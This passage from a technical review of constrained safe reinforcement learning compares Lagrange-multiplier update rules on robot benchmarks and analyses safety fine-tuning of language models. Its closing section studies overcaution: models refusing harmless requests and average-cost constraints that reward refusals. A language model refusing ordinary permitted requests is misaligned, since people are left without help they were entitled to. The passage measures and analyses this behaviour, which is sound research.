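| PointPush1 | 10 | 11.9 ± 2.4 | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | Dual ascent |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 28.1 ± 5.9 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 20.4 ± 3.3 | PID |
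| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 26.6 ± 15.7 | Dual ascent |
| Hopper | 400 | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 29.8 ± 12.7 | Dual ascent |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 | Dual ascent |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 | Fixed λ |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 18.6 ± 7.6 | PID |
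| Ant | 400 | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 | Dual ascent |

Dual ascent is best in seven of the 16 settings, PID in six and the fixed λ in two. No method met the limit of 25 on PointGoal1. Five of these wins are uncertain because the winner's lead in return over the next-best method that met the limit is about one standard error or less.

The methods differ more clearly in their violations. PID and the fixed λ each exceeded the limit in seven settings, and dual ascent in four. Dual ascent was never more than 11% over, whereas PID's average cost on PointGoal1 was 27.5 against a limit of 10. On that task, dual ascent had a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6. PID's return was higher, at 22.3, but only because it greatly exceeded the cost limit.

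On PointCircle1 with a limit of 25, the fixed λ had the opposite problem and produced a cost of only 4.8. Its return of 45.2 was still just 2% below PID's 46.1 and was higher than dual ascent's 41.8. Multiplier overshoot can't explain the low cost, because λ was fixed. Spoor and colleagues chose λ from smoothed curves and attribute misses of this kind to the smoothing.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that standard gradient methods often settle inside the limit, although the best policy lies exactly on it whenever the constraint matters. The benchmark gives this claim some support, since dual ascent finished more than 10% inside its limit in seven settings.

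### Differences between seeds

Spoor and colleagues read the standard deviations as evidence that individual seeds may violate a limit that the average satisfies, and for some entries this is certain. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, PID won with a mean cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3 over ten seeds. Because costs cannot be negative, at least one seed must have had a cost of about 60 or more. By the same calculation, at least one seed exceeded the limit in six of the 15 winning entries.

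In other settings, violations are likely but not certain. Dual ascent performed best on PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, with a cost of 9.1 ± 2.5. If the seeds follow a normal distribution, about 35% of them exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need. That would make violations less likely, but it would also reduce return by an amount that depends on the trade-off curve.

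### Comparison with the original PID results

These results seem to contradict Stooke and colleagues, who found that a proportional term reduced total violations on every task they examined, but Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. In a comparable PointGoal1 experiment, with the same gradient rescaling and a limit of 25, Stooke and colleagues used K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, a proportional gain a thousand times larger than Spoor and colleagues used.

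At a steady violation of 10, the proportional term in the benchmark's PID rule adds only 0.001 to λ, which is far too little to have a damping effect. The integral term adds another 0.001 per epoch, or round of training. Dual ascent, with its step size of 0.035, adds 0.35 per epoch according to the published update rule. Raising λ by 1 would therefore take three epochs with dual ascent and nearly 1,000 of the run's 1,750 epochs with the PID rule.

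The benchmark's PID rule is therefore close to a very slow form of dual ascent. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the tasks, warns that too small a proportional gain makes the multiplier update slowly and harms performance. PID exceeded the limit of 10 on three of the four navigation tasks, but was the best method on three of them at a limit of 25. Slow updates would also explain these results, because the multiplier starts at 1 and a tighter limit generally requires a larger value.

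The two papers also measure different things. Stooke and colleagues add up violations over all of training, whereas Spoor and colleagues average cost over the last 5%. A cost that alternates between 15 and 35 has the same average as a steady cost of 25, so the benchmark's main results reveal little about oscillation. However, they show that PID is not a safe default without tuning. The benchmark's ten seeds per setting make this finding more reliable than it would be with the four runs per setting that Stooke and colleagues used. Spoor and colleagues consider the PID gains they used the most common choice in practice and recommend testing others.

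### Scaling the correction to the constraint

*CSPO*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures violations during training more directly. Its update takes account of how sharply cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. For a violation of 10, the shortest step back to the limit has a length of about 2 if the constraint gradient has length 5, and about 20 if it has length 0.5. CSPO therefore uses this weight on the cost gradient:

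λ + φ v⁺ / ‖∇v‖²

Here φ is the fraction of the violation v that the extra term is meant to remove. The term is zero when there is slack, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem.

In the one-parameter oscillator model, a quadratic penalty adds damping of cb², where b is the steepness of the constraint. CSPO adds damping of φ regardless of b, and only during violations. Steeper constraints oscillate faster and need more damping, so CSPO's scaling does not address the multiplier's lag itself. It mainly prevents single steps large enough to carry the policy across the limit.

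The experiments used nine tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. When the cost exceeded its limit on PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 epochs to return within the limit under CSPO, 4.1 under APPO, 6.5 under PID and 7.1 under dual ascent. CSPO recovered faster than PID and dual ascent on all nine tasks, and faster than APPO on six. These results suggest that CSPO shortens violations near the limit, although five seeds leave some of the differences uncertain.

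PID recovered faster than dual ascent on seven tasks but also had more violations on seven. The violation counts appear to be numbers of epochs above the limit, so they cannot separate oscillation from sampling noise. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, noise alone will put its measured cost above the limit about half the time.

CSPO's PID baseline reached a return of only 6.4 on PointGoal, with a cost of 25.1. In the benchmark of Spoor and colleagues, PID reached a return of 24.7 on PointGoal1, with a cost of 30.8 under the same limit. Both papers used the OmniSafe software library, but their networks, training lengths and gradient scaling differ. A ranking of update rules may therefore depend as much on these settings as on the rules.

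The paper warns that noisy cost gradients can make CSPO's scaling less effective, and a tail constraint would make this problem severe. An epoch contains about 20 runs, so at ε = 0.02 about two-thirds of epochs would contain no tail run. In those epochs the measured gradient would be zero, and the weight, which is the gradient's inverse, would hit CSPO's ceiling. CSPO smooths this weight over time, so the high value would carry over into the next epoch with a tail run and could cause an excessive correction.

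### A benchmark for tail constraints

A version of the benchmark for tail-risk constraints would first have to report the tail of the cost distribution. *Saute RL* (2022) includes such figures for Car Goal, measured during training. A PID method had a lower average cost than an ordinary Lagrangian method (13.7 compared with 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 compared with 64). A method with a CVaR constraint had an average cost of 1.0 and a 99th percentile of 39, and earned about 7% less reward than either of the other two.

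Newer work still focuses on average cost. Yu and colleagues tested their multiplier rule on 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark with first-person camera views, using average-cost limits of 5 or 50. Among runs with equal reward, their rule gives the least weight to those with the highest cost, whereas a tail constraint needs to give those runs the most weight.

Measuring CVaR would require fresh runs of each final policy. In the earlier exponential example, reaching a standard error of 10% at ε = 0.02 took about 10,000 runs. At 1,000 steps per run, that is 10 million steps per policy. Testing all 480 policies from the comparison would add only about 6% to the benchmark's total simulation. Repeating the test 20 times during training, however, would take nearly six times as many steps as training the policy.

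The trade-off curves would also have to show return against CVaR, using policies trained with a CVaR penalty. These curves could have real dents, because randomly mixing two policies averages their expected costs but not necessarily their CVaRs. Suppose one policy never incurs a cost and another incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of runs. At ε = 0.005, their CVaRs are 0 and 100. Picking one at random with equal probability before each run gives a cost of 100 in 0.5% of runs, so the CVaR is still 100, while the return is only the average of the two. If the limit falls within a dent, no fixed λ makes a policy at the limit optimal. A multiplier might then keep switching between an overly cautious policy and one that violates the constraint, even with perfect estimates.

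Finally, the benchmark should report the multiplier's path and, as Tangri and Calliess did, how many seeds meet the tail limit. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Even if all ten met the limit, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

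## Evidence from language-model training

Developers can use the same training loop to make a chatbot less harmful. The policy is a large language model, its actions are tokens (words or parts of words), and a run is one complete answer to a prompt. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model that scores harm and a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight of harm relative to helpfulness.

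### The Safe RLHF loop

Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below.

Dai and colleagues initially required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with an expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d. They set d = 0 in the first of three training rounds and d = −3 in the other two. The policy update uses PPO and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do. The multiplier update uses a moving average of the cost, C̄, and acts on the logarithm of λ:

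ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d)

This keeps λ positive but makes it change more slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and a steady violation of 1, λ takes about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1. With a slack of 1, it falls from 5 to 1 in about 20. λ therefore falls quickly when it is too large, but rises slowly after it has dropped far during a safe period. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also process images.

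Training started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the answers as more helpful. New preference data in each round and deliberately provocative prompts from the second round on contributed to these gains, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the multiplier. Because 2.45% of answers were still harmful, the worst 1% were all harmful.

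A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved the model less than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should give the same trade-off. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or the test may not have included a fixed weight close enough to the final λ.

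Dai and colleagues also plot λ and the smoothed cost for the first round. They report that λ was smaller once the model met its constraint, which avoided excessive training for harmlessness. The plot covers only an average-cost constraint, and they do not quantify overshoot or oscillation.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

In the robot tasks, costs were never negative, so a safe run could dilute a harmful run's cost in the average but not cancel it. Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe answers negative costs, which can cancel the positive costs of harmful answers.

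Suppose 98% of answers have a cost of −4 and 2% have a cost of 20. The average cost is −3.52, which satisfies a limit of −3, but the CVaR at ε = 0.01 is 20. With these two costs, up to 4.2% of answers can be harmful while the average stays within the limit. If the harmless answers become even safer, with a cost of −5, up to 8% can be harmful.

A constraint on the worst 1% would prevent this, but it would be estimated from only about five answers in a batch of 512. Safe RLHF samples two answers per prompt, so those five could come from as few as three prompts and may not be independent. If the contributions of the two answers to each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the full batch is as informative as about 341 independent answers.

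### Penalising only the unsafe answers

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with its positive part:

E[C⁺] ≤ 0

Negative costs now count as zero, so the constraint holds only if practically no answer is unsafe. In each batch, the policy update uses the reward for every answer but the cost only for unsafe ones.

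Peng and colleagues applied RePO to Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. In one test, the initial model met the average-cost limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

RePO's penalty is the CVaR excess with the threshold fixed at η = 0, so RePO doesn't need to estimate VaR. But only unsafe answers carry information about the constraint, so each batch contains fewer informative answers as the model becomes safer, as with a chance constraint. Also, because the expected rectified violation E[C⁺] is never negative, plain dual ascent can raise the multiplier λ but never lower it.

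### CVaR as a fine-tuning objective

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) maximises the CVaR of the reward instead of constraining a cost, so it needs no multiplier for harm. Its algorithm, RA-RLHF, first updates on whole batches, then gradually restricts updates to the lowest-scoring answers, a schedule adapted from CeSoR.

GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J were trained to continue film reviews positively, and GPT-2 was also trained to continue online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts; higher scores are better.

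| Task | Model | Standard RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 results are averages over three seeds, and the gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the differences between seeds. The GPT-J result comes from one seed. On the film reviews, RA-RLHF slightly worsened GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts real text, from 44.3 to 47.4.

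These scores measure performance on the hardest prompts, not the worst answers, so a model could improve on them and still give a terrible answer to an ordinary prompt one time in a thousand. Chaudhary and colleagues also used wide tails, with fractions of 0.2 to 0.4 in a sensitivity test on the film reviews. A batch of 512 would then contain at least 100 informative answers. In their stability tests, they tracked rewards and answer lengths, not gradient variance.

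In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model for a range of tail fractions, so that users can choose the level of caution after training. They tested the method on two Pythia models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report that the single model performs about as well as models trained separately for each tail fraction.

Liu and colleagues' objective defines a separate tail for each prompt. Getting one example from the worst 1% of answers to a prompt would take about 100 answers, so a second network learns to predict the threshold η from the prompt and the tail fraction. For B prompts with N answers each, they bound the gradient's estimation error at order 1/(BN) + 1/B. More answers per prompt reduce only the first term. The stated rate does not show how the error depends on the tail fraction, although the estimator divides by that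 fraction.

### Constraints on the cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do use a multiplier. Their method, RAD, compares the model's costs with those of a reference model, quantile by quantile. If Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and w(q) is a weight, the constraint is

∫ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q_model(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ

The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, meaning the model's cost is no higher than the reference's at any quantile. Weighting the quantiles equally covers the whole distribution, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives a CVaR version.

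The constraint counts only improvements, so it can hold even when the tail gets worse. For example, in the CVaR version with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, a model could lower costs by 12 between the 90th and 99th percentiles but raise them by 200 in the worst 1%. The left-hand side would be 10.8, so the constraint would hold, yet CVaR at ε = 0.1 would rise by 9.2. Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the constraint lowers CVaR by at least κ if no quantile gets worse. They expect such worsening to nearly vanish by the end of training.

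The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, using reward and cost models based on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. The cost model rated 55% of the initial model's answers safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF. The table shows five versions of RAD over three seeds. The last column gives each version's win and loss percentages against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

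| Weighting | Safe answers | Average cost compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench: won, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | Higher | 28.6, 24.9 |
| Rising exponentially towards the worst | 96 ± 1% | No clear difference | 28.0, 19.9 |
| Rising linearly towards the worst | 94 ± 3% | No clear difference | 34.2, 28.9 |
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | No clear difference | 38.0, 39.8 |
| Near one quantile (VaR) | 88 ± 10% | Higher | 39.6, 31.8 |

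The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst 10%, as intended. Its lead on HarmBench is well within the variation between seeds. The last two versions gave fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF on average, although Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD models as consistently safer. The reward model rated the CVaR, linear and VaR versions as less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other two as about equally helpful. The constraint may not explain all these differences, because RAD also uses a different policy-gradient method.

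RAD pools answers from all its processors to estimate the quantiles. With Safe RLHF's default of 16 prompts per processor, two answers per prompt and RAD's two processors, a step would yield 64 answers. On average, about six would be in the worst 10% and fewer than one in the worst 1%.

RAD also approximates the gradient of each quantile. The exact gradient requires dividing by the probability density at that quantile, but RAD omits this step because the density is unknown. For exponential costs with mean 1, the density is 0.5 at the median and 0.01 at the 99th percentile, so the omission reduces the 99th percentile's weight relative to the median by a factor of 50. This avoids the noise of dividing by a small, uncertain number, but the policy update puts less emphasis on extreme costs than the chosen weights imply.

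### High-confidence tests

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address sampling error rather than the shape of the cost distribution. Their method, HC-RLHF, tests the trained model using an upper confidence bound on its cost. They report that it produced safe models with high probability for Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B, and that it can improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods.

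The bound is still on the average cost. In the earlier example, where 2% of answers have a cost of 20, a test on 10,000 answers would give an upper 95% bound of about −3.46, so the model would pass a limit of −3 despite its harmful answers. The same kind of test could instead bound the proportion of harmful answers. Because the test uses a fixed model, oscillations during training would not distort the result.

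### The multiplier under a tail constraint

Of these methods, only RAD updates a multiplier under a tail-weighted constraint, and Chittepu and colleagues do not report how λ changed during training or the variance of the gradient. None of these studies therefore measures multiplier instability under a tail constraint in a language model.

The robot simulations cannot fill this gap, because language-model training usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. The penalty adds curvature to the objective, which acts as friction in the oscillator model. In the earlier example of a choice between "fast" and "slow", friction was zero, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would raise it to at least 0.4. The amount of damping the penalty provides in a real language model is unknown, and noisy tail estimates could still disturb λ.

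Some alternatives avoid the problem by not updating a multiplier during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model generates answers.

### Errors in the cost model

In language-model training, a separate network called the cost model predicts the cost, whereas a robot simulator can usually measure it exactly. The cost model's predictions are likely to be worst for rare kinds of harm, because it has few examples of them to learn from. Safer models also produce fewer harmful answers to label, which is one reason Safe RLHF needed provocative prompts in later rounds.

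The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test answers correctly. If it is equally accurate for safe and unsafe answers, and 1% of a batch of 512 is harmful, it would flag about four of the five harmful answers and about 72 harmless ones. The highest scores may be more reliable than those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but overall accuracy does not show whether they are.

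Random errors in the cost model also affect a tail constraint more than an average. If true costs are normally distributed with mean −6 and standard deviation 2, CVaR at ε = 0.01 is −0.7. If the cost model adds independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the average stays at −6 but the measured CVaR rises to 1.5. With a limit of 0, λ would rise even though the true CVaR is within the limit. Sampling more answers does not help, because the tail of the predicted costs includes harmless answers with large positive errors. If the cost model misses a type of harm altogether, answers with that harm never enter the tail, so the penalty does not discourage them.

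### Refusal of harmless requests

An overly conservative language model refuses harmless requests. For example, it may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question resembles a request for help with violence. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe without helping the person asking.

Under an average-cost constraint, a model can use refusals to offset harmful answers. For example, one refusal with a cost of −10 offsets two harmful answers with a cost of 5 each. A tail constraint removes this incentive to refuse, because lowering the cost of an already safe answer does not change the worst 1%. A tail constraint can still cause refusals if λ is too high or if the cost model assigns high costs to harmless answers.

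Safe RLHF and RAD measure helpfulness with ratings and win rates, mostly on prompts chosen for their safety risk. These measures do not distinguish refusals from other losses of quality. The lower helpfulness of RAD's CVaR version could therefore reflect more refusals, vaguer answers or both.

A better test would be to count refusals on a fixed set of harmless prompts throughout training and plot them alongside λ. If refusals rise and fall with λ, an overshooting multiplier is a likely cause. If λ is steady and the cost model gives high costs to full answers to the refused prompts, the cost model is the more likely cause. Refusals may also persist after λ has fallen, because the model rarely samples anything else. If it fully answers a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples two answers per visit to that prompt, a full answer will appear about once every 500 visits. Until then,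 the reward part of the update has no full answer to reinforce.
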